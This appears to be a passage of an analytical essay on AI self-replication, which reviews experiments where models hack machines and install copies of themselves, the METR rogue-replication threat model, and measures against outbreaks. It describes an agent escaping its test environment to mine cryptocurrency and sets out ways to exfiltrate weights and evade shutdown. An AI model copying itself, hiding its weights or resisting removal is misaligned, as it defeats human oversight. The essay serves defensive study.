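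That is a lot of copies but not much computing power, since a large AI data centre has tens of thousands of chips. The real figure might be lower still. The 15 boxes shared a local network, but boxes in different homes would have to pass their results over the internet. A group that needs all its boxes also stops when one goes offline. If each box is on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on only 46% of the time.

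A model small enough for a single cheap device avoids those problems but is much less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tested a model with 1 billion weights on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It correctly converted "about a third" to 33, but it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. This is one person's trial of a very small model, but it illustrates why the researchers connected 15 boxes rather than using one.

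### Setting up and spreading

In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman asked Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights, to get another small model running on unfamiliar hardware. The machines ranged from small circuit boards to Macs and gaming PCs, and they needed different software. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. A language model could do much better than a fixed script at this kind of task.

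They also tested what happens when models leave notes for later copies. In the first generation, small models succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time. With notes from their predecessors, later generations succeeded up to 84% of the time. That figure is from the best generation, so the typical improvement may have been smaller. Still, it means that copies with identical weights could get better at spreading without retraining.

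The experiment that attracted the most attention used eight cloud machines behind a firewall that imitated Android devices. The researchers put a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Because there were only five trials, the true rate of complete success could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. None of the smaller models the researchers tested completed the whole process.

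The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server and installed a model with 8 billion weights on them. The devices also accepted connections without a login, so the worm didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman say this makes the result an upper bound on success in the real world.

A model's safeguards wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks.

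### Whether the Anthropic test could have failed

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, sharply criticized the study, pointing out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines had been "deliberately left unauthenticated." "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and even then it didn't demonstrate what the headline claimed. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), he saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in it. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and *The Register*'s Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections.

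Kurtzer is right that there was no hacking. He is also largely right about self-replication, because the model that did the reasoning stayed on its server, and the small models it left behind might not have been able to continue without it. But the test wasn't trivial, since GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed it.

Zhou and Freeman had conceded much of this in the original post. They called their tests simplified and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." They claimed that small models may soon be capable enough to become one. Kurtzer's objections show that Zhou and Freeman haven't demonstrated such a system, but they don't settle whether one is months away.

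The missing login is also less artificial for TV boxes than it would be for a bank's servers. Conventional malware already infects these devices in large numbers, including the 2 million in Kimwolf. *Greedyrat Turns Android TV Boxes Into a Money-Printing Cloud Phone Farm* (Alex.Turing, November 2026) describes another operation that makes money from hijacked boxes. An internet domain its malware uses had query volumes in the tens of millions. The boxes are evidently not hard to get into, but running a useful model on them is much harder.

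### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman measured how quickly small open-weight models had improved and extended the trend. If the trend continued, models with 30 billion weights or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small self-replicating models might be possible soon afterwards. Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate.

Palisade's results suggest that the forecast was too cautious in one respect. Qwen3.6-27B is below the 30-billion-parameter limit, and by May it could already break into a server, copy itself there and start the copy in a third of attempts. This is compatible with the mistakes that Zhou and Freeman saw in models of this size, since the two groups used different tasks and harnesses, and a model can make many mistakes and still succeed a third of the time. But Palisade's results make it hard to name a single date when small models become able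 to replicate.

In other respects, the forecast leaves a lot out. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to run on the hijacked devices, either on one powerful enough or across a slow group like the 15 TV boxes. It might match GLM-5.2 on average and still be worse at this job. It would also need a way into devices that do require a login. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do, which seems more sensible than treating it as a countdown.

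### How fast copies could multiply

If a population of copies doubles every *d* days, one copy becomes *N* copies after *t* days, where:

N = 2^(t/d)

If Zhou and Freeman's "doubling time of days" means three days, the number of copies would reach 13,000 in 41 days and a million in about two months.

Palisade's online simulator, by contrast, produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, or one doubling every 53 minutes, using Opus 4.6's measured speed and success rate. Palisade presents this as an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. It also seems to assume that every copy performs as well as Opus, although the model Opus installed in the experiments was Qwen, which succeeded much less often.

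Both calculations assume exponential growth. The Toronto experiment measured an actual population over time and found that growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the worm ran out of machines that were easy to infect. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. A larger outbreak might behave differently, because the network was small and the copies shared a limited pool of chips, but 1,000 copies will not necessarily spread 1,000 times as fast as one.

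Five days is also very slow for a worm. Guan and colleagues note that this gives defenders more time to respond than a conventional worm would, but they expect this advantage to shrink as models become faster and cheaper to run.

### What has happened outside laboratories

None of the three studies put all the conditions of premise 4 together.

| Condition | Palisade | Toronto | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
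| The agent broke in by itself | Yes, through planted flaws | Yes, through planted flaws | No, the devices had no login |
| The model directing the spread ran on the machines it reached | Yes, for the Qwen agents | Only in a separate test | No |
| The targets had active defences | No | No | No |
| The devices were cheap household ones | No | No | Only in the tests of hardware |

In the closest real events, either people directed the AI or the agents didn't copy themselves. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which attackers used its Claude Code agent. According to Guan and colleagues, the agent carried out 80% to 90% of the operations, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers didn't need the agent to copy itself, because they could keep using Anthropic's service until the company stopped them.

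In a December 2025 study that Live Science mentions, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That is closer to the worry, because the agent was acquiring something of value without being told to, though mining cryptocurrency is different from making copies of itself.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, for more incidents like the four in its cybersecurity tests. It looked for signs of internet access and found no further serious cases. This is fairly good evidence that such accidents are rare at Anthropic, but it isn't evidence about open-weight models that other people run.

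No one appears to have publicly documented an AI agent breaking into strangers' computers and leaving working copies of its own model there. A large outbreak would be hard to miss, particularly if the worm did as little to hide itself as the Toronto one, but a small one might go unnoticed. For example, the owner of a TV box that already has ordinary malware on it might notice only that the box had become slow.

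## What "impossible to switch off" would require

Premise 5 is that people could not remove all the copies. Warnings about this use much the same words for three different claims:

- No single command would stop every copy.
- New copies would appear at least as fast as people removed old ones.
- Nothing that people could do, however costly, would end it.

Most published warnings support only the claim that no single command would stop every copy. Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says that once an agent starts replicating beyond the machines it began on, there is "no single off switch", so people would have to disable every copy. Zhou and Freeman make the same claim when they say there is no central point to shut off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, adds that nobody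 would have the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the systems involved.

These warnings are probably right, but they don't show that the copies would be permanent. People eradicated smallpox even though no single action could cure every case.

Palisade's researchers also argue that an AI could copy itself faster than defenders could remove the copies. In their tests each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a finding that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. But their argument is about people responding by hand, and software could remove copies much faster.

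The claim that nothing would work has the least support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, warns of a "permanent loss of human control" after which shutting down servers becomes ineffective. That can't be literally true of any one server, because a copy stops when its machine does. The difficulty would be shutting down enough servers. *The Closing Window* more carefully describes shutting down a catastrophically dangerous system that can replicate as potentially "extraordinarily difficult", and allows that even extreme measures might fail. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

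### How fast people would have to remove copies

Suppose copies double every three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's rough estimate of "days". That is continuous growth of ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 23% a day. If people remove copies at a continuous rate *r*, the number left after *t* days is:

N = N₀ × e^((g − r)t)

N₀ is the number of copies at the start and *g* is the growth rate. If people remove 30% of the copies a day, the population shrinks by about 7% a day. It halves roughly every ten days, so a million copies would fall to one in about 200 days.

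| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | What happens to a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14 days | They double about every 4 days |
| 20% | 5 days | They double about every 22 days |
| 30% | 3.3 days | They fall to one in about 200 days |
| 50% | 2 days | They fall to one in about 51 days |

A small change in the removal rate can therefore decide whether the population grows or dies out. The population breaks even when copies last 4.3 days on average, long enough for each to make one replacement before someone removes it. The 7% row assumes that half the copies survive for ten days, like the intruders in Palisade's figure. At that rate, companies would remove copies too slowly to stop the population from growing.

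Faster copying would require faster removal. If copies doubled every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulator, people would have to remove the average copy in less than 76 minutes, which nobody could organise by hand. But growth that fast would soon use up the vulnerable machines. The difficulty would then depend on how many machines the copies could hold and how quickly they could retake the ones people had cleaned.

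The outcome would also depend on whether people kept removing copies until none were left. If they removed 30% a day while the copies kept multiplying, a million copies would fall to ten after about 167 days. If they then stopped, the ten could grow back to a million in about 50 days. Even after 200 days of removal, some copies would remain in about one case in five, assuming copies multiplied and disappeared independently at these rates.

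Real rates of growth and removal wouldn't stay constant. Growth would slow as the easily infected machines ran out, as it did in the Toronto experiment. That would help the defenders, but removal would probably slow too, because the last copies would tend to be on machines whose owners were hard to reach or didn't care. Cleaning a machine without repairing the flaw that let the copy in would achieve little, since another copy could get in the same way.

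The example shows that to call a population of copies unstoppable, someone would have to show that copies can't be removed faster than new ones are made. Both rates can be measured once an outbreak has started. "Hard to eradicate" is a much weaker claim, because it can be true even of a population that is shrinking every day.

### What ended earlier outbreaks

Ordinary malware provides the best evidence on removal rates in practice. It has no causal understanding, but people have been trying to remove it for decades.

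Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the WannaCry worm of 2017 almost by accident. He found an unregistered web address in its code and registered it to track the worm. The address turned out to work as an off switch, because the worm checked for it before spreading and stopped if it got an answer.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, lasted much longer. Microsoft had already released a fix for the main flaw it exploited, and a group of companies blocked the web addresses its operators could have used to send it instructions, so the operators could do little with it. But many owners never installed the fix or removed the worm, and hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected years later.

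Emotet depended on central servers, so police could attack those instead. In January 2021, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*, authorities in several countries took over several hundred of its servers and redirected infected machines to servers the police controlled. Investigators had spent nearly two years mapping the network. According to Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, national response teams then received information so they could notify victims and clean up the infected machines. Even so, criminals had rebuilt Emotet by November.

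Kimwolf, the botnet of TV boxes and routers whose computing power Anthropic's researchers estimated, has also been hard to shut down. In January 2026 a security company published the flaw that had let it spread rapidly. That slowed it somewhat, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that other botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices. In March the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which had together infected more than three million devices. KrebsOnSecurity also reports that in May Canadian police arrested a man accused of running Kimwolf. A new version has since appeared, and CyberScoop reports that it is unclear whether the same people made it.

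Kimwolf's history resembles that of Mirai, which infected household devices in 2016 and whose creators released its code. In July 2026 the FBI and Google took down a network linked to devices infected with variants of Mirai, according to *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026). Police can shut down a botnet, but anyone who has its code can start another.

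Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that survived for 23 years, comes closest to the feared case of software with no central off switch. Its infected machines passed instructions to one another without a central server. It also embedded itself in other programs, so infections kept regenerating with no effort from the operator, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Authorities and security companies disabled the Sality botnet in August 2026. According to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026), the security company CrowdStrike tricked the machines into permanently losing contact with the network, so the operator could no longer reach them. CrowdStrike wrote that the properties which made Sality resilient had "also created the conditions for its undoing".

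Most of Sality's decline had happened before that. Techzine's *Police take down 23-year-old Sality botnet* puts its peak at one million infected devices, and CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* puts it at just over 15,000 at the end. Presumably people had repaired or thrown away most of the infected computers. A botnet with no central switch had shrunk by about 98% even though nobody had managed to shut it down.

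### Where an adaptive AI would differ

Most of these operations cut the connection between criminals and infected machines and left cleaning the machines for later. This works because ordinary malware usually waits for orders. A complete copy of an AI agent would have its own model and instructions, so it could carry on after losing contact with everyone. Arresting its operator, if it had one, wouldn't stop it either.

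The AI worms that seem most feasible today depend on other machines. Most copies in the Toronto experiment relied on a model running elsewhere, so shutting down that model would have stopped those copies from planning anything new. A model split across 15 TV boxes needs the boxes to communicate constantly, so the methods that worked against Emotet and Sality might work even better against it.

Repairing software flaws would probably be less effective against an AI agent than against a conventional worm, because the agent could look for another way in. It could also rewrite the part of its code that a defender had learned to exploit, whereas WannaCry could not remove its own off switch. But an AI model needs far more memory and computing power than ordinary malware, which limits how many machines can hold a copy. Copies with identical weights may also share the same weaknesses, so a method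 that stopped one might stop many.

The malware record is therefore fairly good evidence that ending an AI outbreak could take years, but weak evidence that it would be impossible. Defenders against malware had some advantages they might lack against an AI, but they also had less reason to hurry than governments would if they thought millions of lives were at stake.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

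Stopping every running copy of a model would still leave its weight files, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The drive's owner can keep it unplugged for years and then start the model again.

Developers can't easily prove that they have deleted an unreleased model either. Ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a developer that had deleted everything might still be unable to convince a suspicious government. *The Closing Window* describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

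Restricting who can run a model is also much harder than restricting who can train one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Authorities could watch the small number of places that can train such a model and still not know who was running one.

This changes what the removal rate can achieve. Suppose people keep removing copies faster than they multiply, but somebody launches *m* new copies each day from stored weights. The population then settles at:

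N = m ÷ (r − g)

If copies grow by 23% a day, people remove 30% a day and somebody launches one new copy a day, the number of copies settles at about 15. People would have the outbreak under control but could never stop removing copies. Mirai and its descendants persist in a similar way, but unlike that ten-year-old malware, an AI system can become more capable when somebody connects it to a better harness.

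### METR's rogue replication threat model

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR set out a detailed version of the worry in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about. In theirs, AI agents operate without human control, obtain money and computing power, use these to run more copies, and evade attempts to shut them down.

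Unlike a worm, a population of such agents could rent some of its machines and grow as long as its income covered the rent.

The argument that shutdown would be difficult is partly about coordination. The copies could be on machines with many owners, in countries with different laws. Owners could switch off their own machines, but nobody could order all of them to do it. If only some countries acted, copies in the rest could spread back to them.

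Uncertainty about who launched the AI agents could also cause delay. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the research organisation RAND, participants acted as senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as key to shaping the international response. Governments that suspected each other of launching the agents might be slow to cooperate on removing them.

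One objection to this threat model is that today's agents can't manage such a long project. In 2025 *The AI Risk Spectrum* noted that GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time, while the estimated threshold for autonomous replication was tasks lasting weeks. That objection has since weakened. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a METR estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months.

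Another objection is that there may be too few suitable machines. Palisade's researchers acknowledge that only a small fraction of servers on the public internet have the chips to run the models they tested. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding such servers that are also reachable and open to attack. They also expect the number of suitable servers to grow as capable models get smaller and more people install the chips.

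Renting machines would avoid that bottleneck, but it would make the copies depend on businesses that can cut them off. A cloud company can close an account, and a bank can freeze a payment. An agent might open new accounts, but it would have to keep getting past identity checks, which the models in the 2025 RepliBench tests couldn't do. Renting more machines would also take more money and could give more companies the power to shut down some of the copies.

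The difficulty of coordination is also a matter of degree. Countries can cooperate against a network that crosses borders, as the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania did in the Sality operation, with support from Europol. But Europol traced the work behind that operation back to 2017. Kimwolf emerged in October 2025 and lost its servers only five months later, though a population that doubled every three days could double 50 times in that period if it didn't run out of machines. METR's threat model seems right that existing arrangements would be too slow to contain a fast outbreak early on, but it doesn't follow that governments would never catch up.

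### RAND's assessment of extreme measures

If ordinary removal failed, governments might consider more drastic measures. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might conceivably take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. In the scenario, an AI has spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe.

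One option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150.

Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding can weaken the pulse tenfold, and nobody could know the real effect without trying it. The pulses could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

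Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but still extremely harmful, because hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. It would also be very hard, because the internet has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but other routes would remain. The shutdown would make it harder for the AI systems to copy themselves and coordinate, but it would not remove existing copies, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

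The remaining option is to use other AI systems. Vermeer considers programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and "hunter/killer" systems that would find and delete it. These systems might have an advantage, since governments could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But they don't exist yet, and they might also escape control. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the other two but calls it highly speculative.

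Vermeer concludes that existing tools for dealing with a globally distributed rogue AI may not be effective, so governments should plan together and concentrate on prevention. This is the strongest published support for the claim that nothing would work, and *The Closing Window* cites the paper for that purpose. But it falls well short of establishing the claim, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as disconnecting networks or cutting the power to data centres. He thinks these are likely to be critical parts of a response, and preferable wherever people could identify specific targets.

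The claim that nothing could switch the AI off also depends heavily on the assumption that it can survive without human maintainers. Today's computers depend on people to supply electricity, replace broken parts and pay the bills. If people stopped doing this for the affected machines, the copies on them would eventually stop too. That could be ruinously expensive, but it would still work. For the claim to be true, the AI would need to keep its machines running against the wishes of everyone who maintained them.

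### The argument from computability

Some people think a mathematical proof has already settled whether an AI could be impossible to switch off. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever.

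Suppose there were a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determined whether program R would harm people when given input D. Now take any program T with input I. T is isolated and can't affect the outside world. Build a new program that does two things:

1. Run T on I.
2. If T finishes, harm people.

The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so running Harm on it would show whether T finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so Harm cannot exist.

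The proof is correct, but it is about predicting harm, and switching off a computer doesn't require a prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever it would cause harm and lets it act when it wouldn't. Their theorem shows that no strategy can do both perfectly. It still allows a strategy that stops every program nobody has shown to be safe, which would prevent the harm but also stop many harmless programs.

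They also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program. An ordinary laptop can too, apart from the limit on its memory. People routinely switch laptops off even though no procedure can predict everything a laptop might do.

A result about all programs also doesn't rule out answers about particular ones. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, which no general procedure can identify. When the paper appeared, there were about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody knew would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state case, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

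Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and that this works well enough in practice. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That is a good reason not to depend on software that must predict harm before it stops a powerful system. A power switch works whether or not anyone has predicted the harm correctly, provided people can reach all the machines.

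## Technical measures that could limit self-replication

Preventing copies is easier than removing them, and the best way to prevent them depends on how a model would copy itself. A proprietary model's weights would first have to leave the developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a copy needs only a computer to run on, which an agent could rent or hijack.

| Route | Main defences | Who can apply them | What they miss |
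|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary weights leave the developer | Weight security, limits on outgoing data, training to accept shutdown | The developer | Very slow leaks, and weights that are already out |
| An open-weight model runs on rented computers | Identity and payment checks, monitoring of use | Cloud and payment companies | Small customers who look like any others |
| An open-weight model runs on hijacked devices | Repairing flaws, requiring logins, separating networks, monitoring | Owners and manufacturers | Devices that nobody looks after |

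### Keeping proprietary weights in

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. Level 1 is likely to stop amateurs, level 3 is likely to stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. An AI agent that tried to take its own weights would resemble an insider, because it already works through the developer's computers. Level 3 therefore seems like a minimum, and a model that was very good at hacking would call for a higher level.

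A developer can restrict which people and programs may read the weight files and block large transfers. But the servers that run the model have to hold the weights and also send responses to customers, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Someone who took over such a server could hide pieces of the weights in those responses. If the server sent out 1,000 gigabytes a day, they could steal a 1,000-gigabyte model in about a day. A lower limit on outgoing data would slow the theft, but would also limit how many customers the developer could serve.

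Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the responses instead. A model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If a separate, trusted computer repeats the calculation with the same prompt and seed, it should get nearly the same response. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently, but larger ones suggest somebody has tampered with the response. Checking a response is more efficient than generating it, because the trusted computer can process the whole response at once.

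In their tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. The time needed to leak a model is then at least:

days = model size ÷ (daily traffic × hidden share) = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 × 0.005) = 200

With the same traffic, a 60-gigabyte model could leak in 12 days, so smaller proprietary models need tighter limits. The 200-day figure is also an extrapolation, because the largest model tested had 30 billion weights.

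Rinberg and colleagues point out that a leak lasting months or years might leave a thief with an outdated model. That would matter to a business rival, but an old model can still copy itself. For self-replication, a slow leak helps mainly by giving the developer more time to discover the intrusion. The check is designed for tampered servers, so it doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, or against theft from a backup.

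False alarms are a practical problem for any check that runs constantly. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 250 independent checks is:

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) proposes keeping a running score to detect whether a server is leaking a model's weights. The score starts at 1 and rises when responses look suspicious, but it is designed not to grow on average while the server is honest. If the developer raises the alarm when the score reaches 1,000, the chance of ever flagging an honest server is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the checks continue.

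The method quickly caught the simpler kind of leak on all four models tested. Within 250 responses, it missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token. Leaking a 1,000-gigabyte model at 0.03 bits per token would take about 270 trillion tokens, so the method could still make stealing a whole model impractically slow, but it wouldn't stop small secrets such as passwords from getting out.

### What a developer can do before publishing weights

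None of these measures helps once a developer has published the weights. Refusing requests or closing a customer's account doesn't help either, because a published model runs on computers the developer doesn't control. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls of this kind would be "structurally irrelevant" to stopping a worm like theirs. The developer can release a safer version later but can't make anyone replace the old one.

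It therefore makes sense to test a model's ability to replicate before releasing it, for example with AISI's RepliBench. A worrying result can lead the developer to keep the weights private or to delay release while defenders prepare, though testing alone doesn't limit replication.

Showing that a model is unlikely to replicate itself takes many trials. If it fails in all ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 trials without a success. Even a 1% rate could matter for a model with open weights, because many people could run it and each could try many times.

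The tests also have to account for improvements people will make after testing. A better harness can make a small model much more dangerous, as it did for the Toronto worm, so testers should use the best harness they can build and leave a margin for better ones.

Replication tests can be dangerous themselves. A configuration error like the one behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents could be much worse if it left a replication test connected to the internet. Guan and colleagues recommend that independent experts review the containment plans for such experiments separately from the science, and they call for minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown.

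Developers can also train a model to accept shutdown, though nobody has a general method that guarantees it will. This training is most useful for a proprietary model, because the developer can keep testing and correcting the model after release. For an open-weight model, the training could still prevent some accidents, since most users probably have no reason to train the behaviour out. It offers little protection against a criminal who wants a model that resists removal.

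### Rented computers

An agent that rents a computer needs an account and a way to pay. Banks already verify their customers' identities to make money laundering harder, and some researchers want cloud companies to check their customers too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits Janet Egan and Lennart Heim with proposing these "know your customer" checks for American providers in 2023. A provider would report information about a company, its personnel and its planned use of the computers.

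These checks could be a real obstacle to an agent acting alone, as they were in the 2025 RepliBench tests, although newer models might get past them. If a person opened the account for the agent, the check would at least give investigators someone to question.

Unfortunately, many of the proposals are meant to catch companies training very large models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes checks for customers whose use exceeds a set threshold. A single copy of a small model would be nowhere near it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for each customer's total:

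operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

One of NVIDIA's H100 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a copy used 30% of that capacity for a year, the total would be about 10²² operations. The US government once set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs, which the copy would take roughly 10,000 years to reach. Even 1,000 such copies together would take about ten years.

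The same proposal would have providers report their customers' totals twice a year, which is far too slow if the number of AI copies doubles in days. It also says that providers would probably have to share information, since a customer could split its work among several providers.

Identity checks would only be useful against self-replication if they also covered small customers, which would burden many people who only want to run a website. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports an objection that such checks conflict with privacy rules. This objection would presumably be stronger if the checks covered everyone.

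Cloud companies could also try to work out what their computers are being used for. They already collect general data about customers' workloads, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliably classifying workloads as an unsolved problem when customers try to disguise them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found no systematic tests of how well classification methods work against deliberate evasion.

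Much of this research also aims to detect hidden training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) relies on a difference in energy use between training and inference. Training includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass that produces output, so it uses more energy. Such monitoring might detect a copy that was retraining itself, but it isn't designed to pick out one that was only running, which would make forward passes just as a legitimate customer's chatbot does.

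A provider might do better to monitor what a rented computer does to other computers. If the rented computer attacks them, their owners can complain, and the provider can disconnect it without knowing whether an AI, a person or an ordinary worm was responsible.

### Hijacked devices

Ordinary computer security still works against a model whose weights are public, because an agent that has the weights needs a flaw, a stolen password or a device with no login to get into someone else's computer. According to Guan and colleagues, most real attacks already rely on known flaws, badly configured systems and other recurring weaknesses, and their worm did too.

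Defenders don't have to make every computer impossible to break into. The average number of new copies that each copy makes is roughly:

R = machines it can reach × share with a usable flaw × chance of success

Suppose a copy can reach 30 machines, 10% of them have a flaw it can use, and it succeeds against half of those. Then R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 30 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the outbreak can grow. If the owners repair half the flaws, R falls to 0.75. An outbreak that starts with one copy tends to die out after reaching an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 copies in total. Dividing the network so that each copy can reach only 15 machines has the same effect. Doing both reduces R to about 0.38 and the average outbreak to 1.6 copies.

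This is a simplification, and an AI worm's ability to adapt and try again would make R higher. But Guan and colleagues expect that "even basic segmentation" (dividing a network into separate parts) would have substantially limited the worm in the Toronto experiment. They didn't test this. If the 33 machines had been in three completely separate groups of 11, a worm that started in one group could have reached at most 11 machines.

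They also recommend "zero-trust" networks, in which a computer must prove it has permission for every request, even from inside the network. This makes it harder to use one hijacked computer to get into the next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that dividing networks, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and fixing flaws would still interrupt an adaptive worm's spread.

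Installing security fixes quickly matters a lot. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited months before the worm appeared, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Waiting months would be even riskier with the Toronto worm, which could start using information about a new flaw within hours of publication. But because it took days to spread, an organisation that could test and install a fix in a day or two would have a reasonable chance of protecting most of its computers. Guan and colleagues want more of this work automated, and they suggest using AI to search an organisation's own systems for weaknesses first. That search would also help with reused passwords and bad settings, which software updates don't fix.

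### Noticing a copy

Palisade's test networks had no active defences, and a company that monitors its network might resist self-replication much better. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares them to "soft jelly" and thinks the results might look far less scary in a business with "even a medium level of monitoring".

A large file arriving on a machine that has no use for it can be a sign that an AI has copied itself, but this sign is much less helpful for small models. A 4-gigabyte model is about the size of a film, so monitoring would also have to consider where the file came from and what the computer did next.

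Running the model also leaves signs, because planning attacks keeps a data-centre chip busy. The chip's owner usually knows what work it should be doing, and can investigate if it is busy when nobody has assigned it any. It would make sense to protect computers with these chips first, because copies on weaker machines depend on them to plan new attacks.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built left other consistent traces that security software could detect, but they warn that this is partly because they gave it no way to hide. Its visibility is therefore weak evidence that people would notice a criminal's worm.

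### Household devices

A company may have staff who watch its network, but almost nobody watches a TV box, so its security has to come mainly from how manufacturers build and sell it. Basic measures include requiring a login for remote control, giving each device its own password and installing updates automatically. The login requirement alone would have blocked the route that the worm used in Zhou and Freeman's test.

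The owner of an infected box has little reason to fix it if it still plays films, since most of the harm falls on other people. The manufacturer of a $55 box may have little reason to keep issuing updates. Better designs would take years to replace the devices people already own. Internet providers could help by warning customers whose devices behave suspiciously, though a customer might be unable to repair the box and have to throw it out.

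Partial improvements would still help. Securing half of the 2 million devices in a botnet like Kimwolf would halve the computing power available to an AI that took it over. But Zhou and Freeman don't expect security measures to solve the whole problem. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to make it hard for replicators to spread and also to prepare for a world "where they are here to stay".

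### Defensive AI agents

In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. He expects the future internet to resemble an ecology of attacking and defending agents. Defensive agents could work at any hour and react much faster than people, which would help if copies were multiplying quickly. The "hunter/killer" systems that Vermeer considered for RAND are a more extreme version of this idea.

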